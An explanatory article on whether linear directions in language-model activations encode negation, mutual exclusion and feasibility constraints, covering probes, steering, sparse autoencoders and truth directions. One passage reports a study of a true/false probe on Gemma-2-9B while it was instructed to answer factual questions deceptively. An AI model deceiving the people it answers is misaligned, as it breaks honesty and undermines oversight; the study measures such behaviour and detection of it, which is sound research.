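# Whether Linear Representations in Language Models Can Encode Logical and Feasibility Constraints

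## Directions, constraints and how to test for them

A linear representation is a concept that a neural network stores as a direction in the space of its internal activations. Most of the recent examples come from language models, which write text by predicting one word or word fragment (a token) after another. Researchers have found directions for the language of a text, its sentiment, and whether the person it describes is a man or a woman. A constraint is a rule that excludes some combinations of facts, choices or events. For example, nobody is both alive and dead, and a bishop in chess never moves straight ahead. Determining whether directions can express such rules, as well as single concepts, requires both geometry and experiments.

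### Activations and directions

Transformers are language models built from a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a list of numbers called the activation. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, or as the arrow (vector) from the origin to that point. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running activation at a position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's own vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its output back to the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until another layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove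 information by adding its negative.

A direction is a vector in this space, and researchers treat how far an activation extends along it as the strength of a concept. They compare two directions u and v using cosine similarity, u · v / (|u| |v|), where the dot product u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for antipodal vectors, which point in opposite directions.

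The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions whose contributions add up. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), describes it with two properties: concepts that occur together appear as the sum of their vectors, and a concept that is present more strongly appears as a longer vector. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds. The strong version, that every feature of a network is a direction, has counterexamples, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature that is not a direction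 does not contradict it.

Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to one model, one location in it, one precisely defined feature and one dataset. Their best example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were 62–75% accurate at predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate at predicting whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Only the definition of the feature had changed. Similarly, whether language models represent negation linearly can only be answered for a specified model, layer and set of sentences.

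Angles between directions also need careful interpretation, because training does not single out one correct set of them. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that one can apply any invertible linear map to the output-word vectors and a compensating map to the context vectors without changing any next-word probability. The cosines, however, can change. They propose measuring angles with a different inner product, chosen to make independently varying concepts orthogonal. Exactly opposite directions stay opposite under any such map A, because A(−v) = −A(v), so a cosine of −1 is more reliable evidence than a cosine of 0 or −0.6.

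### Probing and intervening

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and compares it with a threshold. Suppose an invented model has two-dimensional activations, and a probe trained on labelled sentences to detect whether a person is alive has weights w = (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 1. "Ada is breathing" produces the activation (3, 1), which scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. This is above the threshold, so the probe classifies Ada as alive. "Ada lies buried" produces (−1, 0.5), which scores −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the probe classifies her as not alive. The points that score exactly 1 form a straight line across the plane, and a linear probe can only choose where to place that line. In a real model, the line becomes a flat boundary in thousands of dimensions.

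A probe may be accurate only because it has memorised which words go with which label. Researchers therefore run control tasks, which assign random labels to word types to expose probes that succeed by memorising, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. A probe may also pick up features that correlate with the intended one in the data. Park and colleagues note that if French text were mostly about men, a probe for French could absorb information about gender. Similarly, a probe for impossible events might actually detect rare word pairs.

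Three kinds of intervention go beyond probing.

- Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding 2w to the activation for "Ada lies buried" gives (0.2, 2.1), which scores 1.8 and crosses the threshold.
- Ablation removes a direction. Subtracting 2.6w from the activation for "Ada is breathing" leaves (1.44, −1.08), which scores 0.
- Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, usually from an intact input into a corrupted one, to find the place at which the correct answer returns.

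In the steering example, the informative result is whether Ada now answers the door in the text the steered model writes. The new score is not evidence about the model, because adding α times w always raises the score by α|w|², whatever the network does afterwards.

### Storing a feature and recovering it

People often treat "the model stores the concept linearly" and "a linear probe can find it" as one claim. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate them. Suppose there are m features with strengths z₁, …, zₘ. Under linear representation each feature has a representation vector aᵢ, and the activation is the weighted sum

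h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ.

Linear accessibility is the further requirement that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ · h comes out close to zᵢ. Multiplying out gives

bᵢ · h = z₁(bᵢ · a₁) + z₂(bᵢ · a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ · aₘ).

Recovery therefore requires bᵢ · aᵢ to be near 1 and the product of bᵢ with every other feature's representation vector to be near 0. The representation vectors do not need to be at right angles to each other. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". In a numerical version of their example, "cat" is stored as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), 45 degrees apart. A text about a happy cat has the activation (2, 1). The probe vector (1, −1) recovers "cat" and (0, 1) recovers "happy", each with a score of exactly 1.

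Garg and colleagues calculate how many more dimensions a model needs when its features must be recovered linearly. Suppose at most k of the m features are active in any one text. If decoding may be nonlinear, classical results show that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every feature's strength exactly. If decoding must be linear and some small error is acceptable, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling the number of features active at once therefore about doubles the dimensions required for nonlinear decoding and can nearly quadruple them for linear decoding. Adding a bias and a standard increasing activation function to the probe does not improve the order of growth. With either kind of decoding, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports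 the idea of superposition, that models store more features than they have dimensions.

Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the representation vectors of different features are almost parallel, yet linear probes can still distinguish the features. (These cases disappear if all representation and probe vectors have a length near 1.) A high or low cosine between two stored directions is therefore weak evidence about whether the two concepts can be active together. The relevant measure is how the probe for one concept responds to the stored vector of the other. The bounds also assume that any k features may be active together, including "alive" and "dead". This is stricter than necessary for yes-or-no probes on mutually exclusive features, because if the presence of "dead" pushes the score for "alive" below zero, the probe is more clearly correct in answering "no" to "alive".

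### Four kinds of constraint

Exactly one of a statement p and its negation, not-p, is true. For example, either the shop is open or it is not open. If true is 1 and false is 0, the values of p and not-p always add up to 1.

Mutual exclusion is weaker than negation. A drink can't be both green tea and black tea, but coffee is neither, so the two values add up to at most 1. In a linguistic example from Park and colleagues, changing a word from English to French is independent of changing it from male to female, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. It is not independent of changing the word from English to Russian, because the word can't be made both French and Russian. "Alive" and "dead" behave like negations of each other when the subject is a person or an animal, but they are only mutually exclusive when subjects can include stones, which are neither.

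In a logical combination, the truth of the whole depends on the truth of the parts. For example, a cinema admits people who have a ticket and are old enough for the film, while a smoke alarm sounds for smoke or a low battery. A single linear threshold can represent both of these combinations, but it can't represent some others, such as "one or the other but not both".

Feasibility concerns what can happen or what is allowed. A goldfish cannot drive a lorry, whereas a driver can turn left at a junction where a sign forbids it, but in both cases a rule excludes the event. Infeasibility rarely comes from a clash between two fixed concepts. Any two of "goldfish", "drive" and "lorry" can appear together in a sensible sentence, and the event is infeasible only because the goldfish is the one driving the lorry.

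### Readable, used, enforced

Each of these constraints may be readable, used or enforced. A constraint is readable if a linear probe can recover it, or whether it is met, from the activations of examples the probe has not seen. It is used if changing the activation along the direction changes the model's behaviour as the constraint predicts. It is enforced if the forbidden combination cannot be expressed at all, because of the geometry or the way it is read out. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and argue that the literature conflates the two. For constraints, there is also the question of enforcement.

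A probe can recover a quantity that contributes little to a model's answers. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, where a closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. This is a simple feasibility constraint. After "([", for example, the only legal closing bracket is "]". On the harder versions of the task, a probe recovered the nesting depth with a correlation of about 0.67, but ablating the depth direction did not lower the models' accuracy. The paper also tested attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier positions to the current one. Cutting the single attention link from the closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart by about 97 percentage points, while cutting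 a random link lowered it by 1.4 points. Patching located this transfer of information in the second layer's attention, since intact activations from before it restored no answers and those from after it restored every answer.

When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors from which attention computes its links, they found that the directions for nesting depth and distance help determine the link. A finding that a direction is not used applies only to the place and kind of intervention tested. The models are also tiny, and one correct retrieval solves their task.

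The same gap appears in a full-sized language model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. The study broke the model's activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. It then ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to them. Two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The contrast shrank in a stricter test that ranked features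 on one half of the data and ablated them on the other. There, features high on both lists flipped 12.2% of the answers, probe-only features 8.5% and random ones 1.0%. Features that matter only to the probe therefore have some influence on the answers, though less than their weight in the probe would suggest.

A vector space cannot enforce a constraint by itself, because any two of its vectors can be added. If a model has a direction for "alive" and a direction for "dead", their sum is as valid a point in the space as any other, so something other than the vector space structure has to rule out the combination.

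A linear representation can rule out a contradiction by putting both concepts on one axis. If "dead" is the exact negative of "alive", one number measures both, and it cannot be above 1 and below −1 at once. Equal amounts of the two cancel to zero, which reads as neither. If the concepts have separate probes, the probes must point in exactly opposite directions to rule out the contradiction. Suppose both probe vectors have length 1, both thresholds are 1, and the cosine between the vectors is c. The shortest activation that passes both tests then has length √(2/(1 + c)), which is 1.4 at right angles, 4.5 at a cosine of −0.9 and 14 at −0.99. At −1, no such activation exists. Nearly opposite probes therefore rule out the contradiction only if something also limits the length of activations. Park and colleagues give each two-valued concept an order, such as male to female, so the reversed concept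 has the opposite sign by definition. Finding that two directions are opposite is an empirical result only if they were measured separately.

A read-out rule can also enforce a constraint. A language model turns its final scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so it cannot give "alive" and "dead" a probability of 0.9 each as the next word. The activation that produces those probabilities may still strongly represent both concepts.

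A nonlinear step between layers may also remove the conflict. For example, one unit could output the strength of "alive" minus that of "dead", with negative results set to zero, and another could do the reverse. The two units can never both be active, whatever their input, so later layers that depend only on them receive at most one of the two concepts.

The remaining source of exclusivity between two concepts is the training data. Few texts describe a person as both alive and dead, so a model trained on them may seldom produce an activation near the sum of the "alive" and "dead" directions. On ordinary sentences, a probe would then never detect both concepts together. Steering along both directions at once would show whether anything besides the rarity of such descriptions prevents the model from representing both.

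## Opposite and mutually exclusive concepts

When a model represents two concepts as opposite directions, the concepts automatically exclude each other. No arrangement of directions does this for three or more concepts. In trained models, the two ends of an axis also often represent unrelated concepts.

### Two concepts on one axis

Two concepts stored in exactly opposite directions, such as "hot" along w and "cold" along −w, automatically exclude each other. This requires no extra dimension and holds even for activations the model never produces in practice.

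However, equal amounts of hot and cold cancel, so a text about a pie that is hot at the edges and equally cold in the middle gives the same zero activation as a text about algebra. Unequal amounts also lose information, since a pie with 5 units of hot and 3 of cold gives the same activation as one with 2 units of hot and none of cold.

A second dimension restores the lost information. If a is the strength of "hot" and b the strength of "cold", the model can store a − b along one axis and a + b along another. A linear probe then recovers a as half the sum of the two coordinates, and b as half their difference (second minus first). But these probes have the vectors (½, ½) and (−½, ½), which are at right angles, so both scores can now be positive. The model can therefore represent the pie as both hot and cold, and the geometry no longer makes the two concepts mutually exclusive. Whether truth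 and falsehood lie on a single axis is an empirical question.

### Three or more categories

Take k categories with vectors v₁, …, vₖ of length 1, and suppose that every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is

|v₁ + … + vₖ|² = k + k(k − 1)c.

A squared length cannot be negative, so c cannot be lower than −1/(k − 1). The vectors reach this limit when they add up to zero. They then form the corners of a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle and regular tetrahedron.

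For k = 2 the limit is −1, and the two vectors point in opposite directions. For k = 3 it is −½, and the vectors are 120 degrees apart, for example along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). For the seven days of the week it is −1/6. For 50 categories it is −0.02, which is about the size of the cosine between two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions. When there are many exclusive categories, even the most symmetrically opposed vectors are therefore almost impossible to distinguish from unrelated ones by their cosine.

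The three-way case also excludes less than the two-way case. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ stand for the red, amber and green of a traffic light. An activation equal to v₁ scores 1 for red and −½ for each of the others. Because the vectors add up to zero, the three scores do too, so they can never all be positive, but two of them can. British traffic lights show red and amber together before they turn green, and the activation v₁ + v₂ scores ½ for red, ½ for amber and −1 for green. This activation equals −v₃, so the same point represents both "red and amber" and "definitely not green".

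With three categories and a threshold of 1 for each probe, an activation of length 2 can pass two probes at once, and the length required falls towards 1.4 as the number of categories grows. Two categories exclude each other at every length only if their directions are exactly opposite. Three categories cannot all be opposite to one another, because if amber and green both point exactly away from red, they point the same way, so exclusion among three or more categories has to depend on something other than the angles.

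### Superposition

Putting two concepts at opposite ends of an axis saves dimensions, so a network may do it even if the concepts do not contradict each other. Such superposition also causes interference, meaning that one active feature changes the scores of others.

In the smallest example, a network represents two features in one dimension. Their strengths, x₁ and x₂, are never negative, and the network stores h = x₁ − x₂. It reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, then h = 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0, both correct. If both are active with a strength of 1, then h = 0 and both outputs are 0 when they should be 1.

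Errors therefore arise only when the features occur together. Suppose each feature is active in 10% of texts, independently of the other. Both are then active in 1% of texts. The squared errors in those texts add up to 2, so the average error over all texts is 0.02. A network that stored only the first feature and always output 0.1 for the second would have an average error of 0.09. If the two features never occur together, the antipodal arrangement has no error.

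In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and co-workers at Anthropic trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks tended to use opposite directions for features that rarely occurred together and, where there was room, perpendicular directions for features that often did. Larger groups of features formed triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. These networks were far simpler than any language model, but the results showed that training alone can produce opposite directions.

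Training favors representing two concepts in opposite directions when they rarely occur together, whatever the reason. "Alive" and "dead" seldom describe the same person because they contradict each other, while rugby and photosynthesis seldom share a paragraph because few people write about both. Two concepts with opposite directions in a trained model could therefore be mutually exclusive or just rarely discussed together.

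### Categories and hierarchies in the output layer

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) derives the shape that a set of categories should take in a real model. The theory covers only the last step of the computation, where the model takes the dot product of the final activation with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with larger dot products get higher probabilities.

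They define the vector for "animal" as one that, when added to the final activation, makes animal words more probable without changing the relative odds among animals, such as those of a mammal against a bird. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector. If "dog" had a larger one than "cat", adding the vector would also make "dog" more probable relative to "cat". All other words must share a single lower value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The shared value for animal words also fixes the vector's length, so that vectors for different categories can be added and subtracted.

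The contrast between mammals and birds is the bird vector minus the mammal vector. A set of categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile is a polytope whose corners are the four vectors. Park and colleagues prove that mutually exclusive categories form a simplex if the model can assign them any combination of probabilities. Raising the probability of fish without changing the odds of mammal against bird requires a direction that points towards fish and is perpendicular to the line from mammal to bird. No such direction exists if all three vectors lie on one line, so they must form a triangle, which is the simplex for three categories. The theorem does not require the triangle to be equilateral or set a particular angle between exclusive categories.

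The theory does predict angles for hierarchies. The animal vector is at right angles to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors, and to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. The mammal and bird vectors are therefore each the sum of the animal vector and a separate part at right angles to it. Because they share the animal vector, the cosine between them should be clearly positive, even though nothing is both a mammal and a bird. Suppose the animal vector and the separate parts all have length 1, and the separate parts of mammal, bird and fish are 120 degrees apart. The cosine between mammal and bird is then (1 − ½)/2 = 0.25, while the cosine between their separate parts is −½. Anyone using negative cosines to find exclusive categories therefore has to subtract the shared part first.

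Park and colleagues measure angles after whitening the word vectors, which means subtracting the average vector and rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a model with 2,048 dimensions and about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. In theory, members of the category should project to 1 and all other words to 0. The held-out words came out near 1 for most categories, and random words came out near 0. When they shuffled the word vectors at random, the held-out words also fell to 0. For most categories, then, the estimated vector also identifies members that were not used to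 estimate it. The noun hierarchy in LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

The paper also calculates the effect of steering. Adding a vector of length 1 that points from plants to animals raises the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, and changes the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by an average of −0.06. These numbers come from dot products between vectors, so they hold for any context, but they describe the model's output layer and not text it wrote. The −0.06 average has a standard deviation of 1.2, so adding the vector does shift the log-odds for individual pairs of words, sometimes towards the reptile and sometimes towards the mammal.

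Finally, the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between child and parent was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, as the theory predicts, but not when it was measured without whitening.

### The same picture from random categories

Critics ran the published code on categories for which the theory makes no such predictions. One set grouped emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness, and another had five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects. The nonsense categories also formed simplices and right angles, and the animal categories still did after the critics replaced the trained word vectors with random ones. Joy and sadness were also at right angles, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine.

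Almost any small set of vectors in a large space forms a simplex, because three random points almost never lie on one line and four almost never lie on one plane. Random vectors in a large space are also nearly orthogonal. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.02, and whitening pushes word vectors further apart. If a model had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make all its word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy would then satisfy the theorem. Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so the effect there is only approximate.

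The result for joy and sadness follows from the theory's definition of a feature. A word that lacks an attribute should have a dot product of zero with the attribute's vector, whether the word means the opposite or something unrelated. Words for sadness and words for furniture should both score zero for joy. Since no word should have a negative score, the vector for joy cannot be used to identify its opposite.

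The 2025 version of the paper includes controls relevant to this critique and acknowledges that nested word lists can produce right angles by themselves. Suppose the vector for "dog" is (1, 0), the vector for "France" is (0, 1), and a meaningless parent category contains both words. If each category's vector is the average of its words, the parent is (½, ½), and the child category that contains only "dog" is (1, 0). The difference between child and parent is (½, −½), which is at right angles to the parent. Consistent with this, shuffled vectors gave cosines near 0 when the word lists were complete, just as the real vectors did.

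Park and colleagues then drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so the child's list was no longer part of the parent's. The real vectors still gave cosines near 0, while the shuffled ones moved to around −0.2, roughly nine times the typical cosine between random directions in magnitude. Randomly chosen parents also gave cosines far from 0. Sibling categories had the positive cosines that the theory predicts, and these disappeared after shuffling. The right angles between levels of the hierarchy therefore reflect meaning to some extent.

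None of these controls covers the polytopes, so the critique still applies to them. Exclusive categories form a simplex in Gemma, but so do lists of random objects, so the shape is not evidence that the model treats the categories as exclusive. Even if the simplex did reflect meaning, a model could still represent two categories at once. By the paper's definitions, adding both the mammal vector and the bird vector to an activation makes both dogs and robins more probable, at the expense of everything else.

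### Why sparse autoencoders split an axis

The output layer has a labelled vector for every word, but deeper layers have no labels, so researchers often search them for directions with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Standard SAEs give every feature a strength of zero or more. If a model stores "man" as 3d and "woman" as −3d, for some direction d, a standard SAE needs one feature for d and another for −d, because no positive multiple of d equals −3d. A researcher reading the feature list then finds "man" and "woman" as separate entries, with no sign that the model stores them on one axis.

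*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives three common SAE designs from a classical method for describing data with few components, and shows that in each design the rule that keeps the number of active features small also forbids negative strengths. One of these designs, TopK, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The paper's replacement, also called AbsTopK, keeps the k scores furthest from zero, along with their signs. If four features score 0.9, −2.1, 0.4 and −0.3 and k is 2, TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.4, while AbsTopK keeps 0.9 and −2.1.

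Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs of each kind on four language models with up to 4 billion parameters. AbsTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately at most levels of sparsity. In pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", they found a single feature that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

Zhu and colleagues also used the features for steering and tested the effect on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Higher scores here mean safer behaviour. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK. The difference-in-means method, which needs labelled examples and subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other, reached 80.6. In the other three settings tested, difference-in-means beat AbsTopK by 0.3 to 1.0 points. AbsTopK preserved the models' general knowledge at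 least as well as every other steering method. These results support using signed features for steering, but they are weaker evidence on whether models store opposites on shared axes. The paper's main evidence for that is the "man" and "woman" feature.

A signed feature can't be positive and negative at once, so if an AbsTopK SAE assigns "man" and "woman" to opposite signs of one feature, the two concepts exclude each other in that SAE's description. This exclusion comes from the researcher's description, since the model's activations are the same whichever SAE someone trains on them.

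### What lies at the two ends

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, built another SAE with signed features and checked whether the two ends of each feature are opposites. Each feature measures how far an activation extends along its direction. The feature stays off if that value falls within a learned band around zero, and otherwise takes a positive or negative strength.

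If a fraction p of a model's features come in antipodal pairs, a signed SAE needs only 1 − p/2 times as many features as a standard one. Wieciech and colleagues tested the extreme case, p = 1, by halving the number of features. They compared 16,384 signed features with 32,768 non-negative ones on activations from three places in the middle layers of Pythia-1B and of SmolLM3-3B, with about 64 features active per token. The signed SAE explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 points more of the activations' variance than the standard SAE, and its share of features that never activated was 35 to 82 points lower.

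Half as many signed features can thus perform nearly as well, as one would expect if concepts came in opposite pairs. To test this, Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 features that were active in both directions and collected text passages from each side. Two language models described the two sides without knowing which was positive, then classified how the sides were related. Of the 135 features on which the models agreed, only 2 (1.5%) had sides that were coherent opposites. One of these had concrete, countable nouns at one end and abstract plurals at the other. The sides were unrelated in 64% of cases, compared with 65% when the researchers paired sides from different features at random and 63% for pairs of features in the standard SAE that pointed in nearly opposite directions.

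Agreement between the judges was only moderate, but both recognised all four clear opposites that the researchers had included as a check. The signed SAE may also miss some real opposites. In a toy test with known antipodal pairs, it learned one signed feature per pair when only one pair was active at a time, but did so for fewer than 5% of the pairs when two or more were active. Real activations contain many active features at once. Even so, the result for nearly opposite features in the standard SAE shows that a cosine close to −1 between two learned features is poor evidence that they have opposite meanings.

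The two ends of a signed feature have opposite effects on the model, although their meanings are mostly unrelated. Wieciech and colleagues set each feature to strongly positive and strongly negative values and compared the resulting changes in the log-probabilities of all next tokens. The correlation between the two sets averaged −0.83, so tokens that became more likely under one setting mostly became less likely under the other. For random directions, the correlation was between +0.35 and +0.49, because changing the activations in either direction mainly damaged the prediction. It was also positive, between +0.38 and +0.71, for the two members of a nearly opposite pair in the standard SAE.

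Superposition may explain both findings. An SAE that has to describe activations with few features benefits from putting two features on one axis if they rarely occur together. Steering towards one end of the axis and away from the other then works, but the concepts at the two ends are seldom logical opposites, because most concepts that rarely occur together are unrelated.

### Exclusivity in next-word probabilities

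Researchers can also test whether a model's predictions are consistent with mutual exclusivity, regardless of the geometry of its representations. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) does this with a framework called ModelLog and a set of tests called ProbCT. ModelLog treats "this word is a valid continuation here" as a statement that is true with some probability, then calculates the probability that a logical formula combining such statements is true.

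The raw probability of a next word is a poor measure of whether the word is valid, because the valid continuations have to share a total probability of 1. ModelLog therefore multiplies the odds of each word by e to the power of C, where C is the entropy of the distribution over the most probable words. This factor is roughly the number of plausible alternatives. If a word has a raw probability of 2% and there are about 50 plausible alternatives, its odds become 50 × 0.02/0.98, or about 1, so its probability of being valid is about 50%.

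For mutual exclusivity, ProbCT takes an opening such as "A Golden Retriever is a" and two continuations that cannot both be right, such as "mammal" and "reptile". Let p and q be their probabilities of being valid. The probability that exactly one of them is valid is

P = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Random guesses would satisfy this condition half the time, so an example counts as consistent if P is above ½. Since 1 − 2P = (1 − 2p)(1 − 2q), P is above ½ exactly when one of p and q is above ½ and the other is below. This makes the test stricter than mutual exclusion, because a model that rejects both "mammal" and "reptile" fails even though the two rejections don't contradict each other. A model that accepts "reptile" and rejects "mammal" passes.

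Richardson and colleagues generated the examples from two databases of facts, filtered them with a language model, and had people check a sample. They tested 12 pre-trained models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of consistent examples for the smallest and largest models in each family. The spatial examples pair statements such as "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in France", and the negation examples pair a statement with its negation.

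| Model | Exclusive categories | Exclusive locations | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 48.7 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.7 | 23.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0 | 31.5 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 | 16.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.2 | 9.1 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.9 | 12.6 | 20.9 |

Qwen3-8B, the best of the 12 models on exclusive categories, was consistent in 68.2% of examples. Larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones in two families and worse in the third. The scores for locations and negation were far below the 50% expected from coin flips, so the models usually gave both options the same verdict.

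The low scores for locations depend heavily on the calibration. When Richardson and colleagues instead set C to the logarithm of the number of plausible words, Gemma-3-12B's score rose to 59.4%. The paper gives its score under the standard method as 23.8% in one place and 18.5% in another. The logarithm of the number of words is never smaller than their entropy, so this change can only raise p and q. An example can therefore go from failing to passing only if both were below ½. So in at least 35% of the examples, the standard method had counted both locations as invalid, which does not violate exclusivity. "Paris is in" has many good continuations that are not countries, such as "the north" or "trouble", and each takes probability away from "France". The negation scores, by contrast, stayed low under every calibration.

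ProbCT also tests hierarchies. A Golden Retriever is a dog and therefore a mammal, so a model that accepts "dog" should also accept "mammal". Among the Gemma models, consistency with such implications fell from 79.7% for the smallest to 45.2% for the largest, and it also fell in the other two families. Between the smallest and largest Gemma, the average probability that the narrower word is valid rose from 0.53 to 0.70, while the probability for the broader word fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Richardson and colleagues caution that this does not make the larger models worse reasoners. A next-word probability partly measures what people tend to write, and people who write about Golden Retrievers call them dogs far more often than mammals.

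## True, false and neither

Many models have directions that separate true statements from false ones. Storing truth and falsehood at opposite ends of one axis seems natural, because a representation can't point in both directions at once. However, these directions can fail to separate true from false when a statement contains "not", and a single axis has no obvious position for statements about which the model has learned nothing.

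### Probes that failed on negated statements

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. All their training statements were affirmative. The classifier failed when Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested it on statements containing "not", because it had learned a feature that correlates with truth only in affirmative statements.

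Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters represent the truth of simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and their negations. To find which activations cause the model's answer, they copied activations from a prompt about Toronto being in Canada into the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto. Copying the activations over the statement's last word and full stop moved the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", so the rest of the study concentrated on that position.

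In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for affirmative city statements was opposite to the direction for negated ones. A few layers later the two directions were at right angles, and later still they aligned. Increasing model size had a similar effect. For statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the directions from false to true were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the largest model.

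Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features are involved, truth and a second that could be close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". Association therefore rises with truth in affirmative statements and falls with it in negated ones. The probabilities the largest model assigned to the statements show the same reversal, with a correlation with truth of 0.85 for affirmative city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot tell the two features apart.

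### Truth and polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into an equation. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

x = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same form and topic. The truth value τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is a truth direction whose sign depends on polarity.

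Setting p = +1 gives x = μ + τ(t_G + t_P), so affirmative statements separate along t_G + t_P. Setting p = −1 gives x = μ + τ(t_G − t_P), so negated statements separate along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two directions is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

When t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative, and a probe that points along the affirmative direction inverts on negated statements.

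Suppose t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 2) and μ = 0. A probe trained only on affirmative statements then has weights (1, 2), and a probe along t_G has weights (1, 0). Both use a threshold of 0.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Affirmative probe | General probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
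| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe classifies the first two statements correctly and the last two incorrectly. It labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, so it also breaks the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. The general probe satisfies this rule.

The second coordinate is positive for both sentences about France and negative for both about Japan. The product τp is +1 whenever the sentence is true once any "not" is removed. In these examples, t_P therefore measures whether the city and the country belong together, which fits Marks and Tegmark's idea of association.

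Bürger and colleagues estimated the two vectors by least squares from statements on six topics and the negations of those statements, using layer 12 of the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. The AUROC along t_G was 0.98 for affirmative and negated statements together. The AUROC along t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Five other models had a similar two-dimensional structure.

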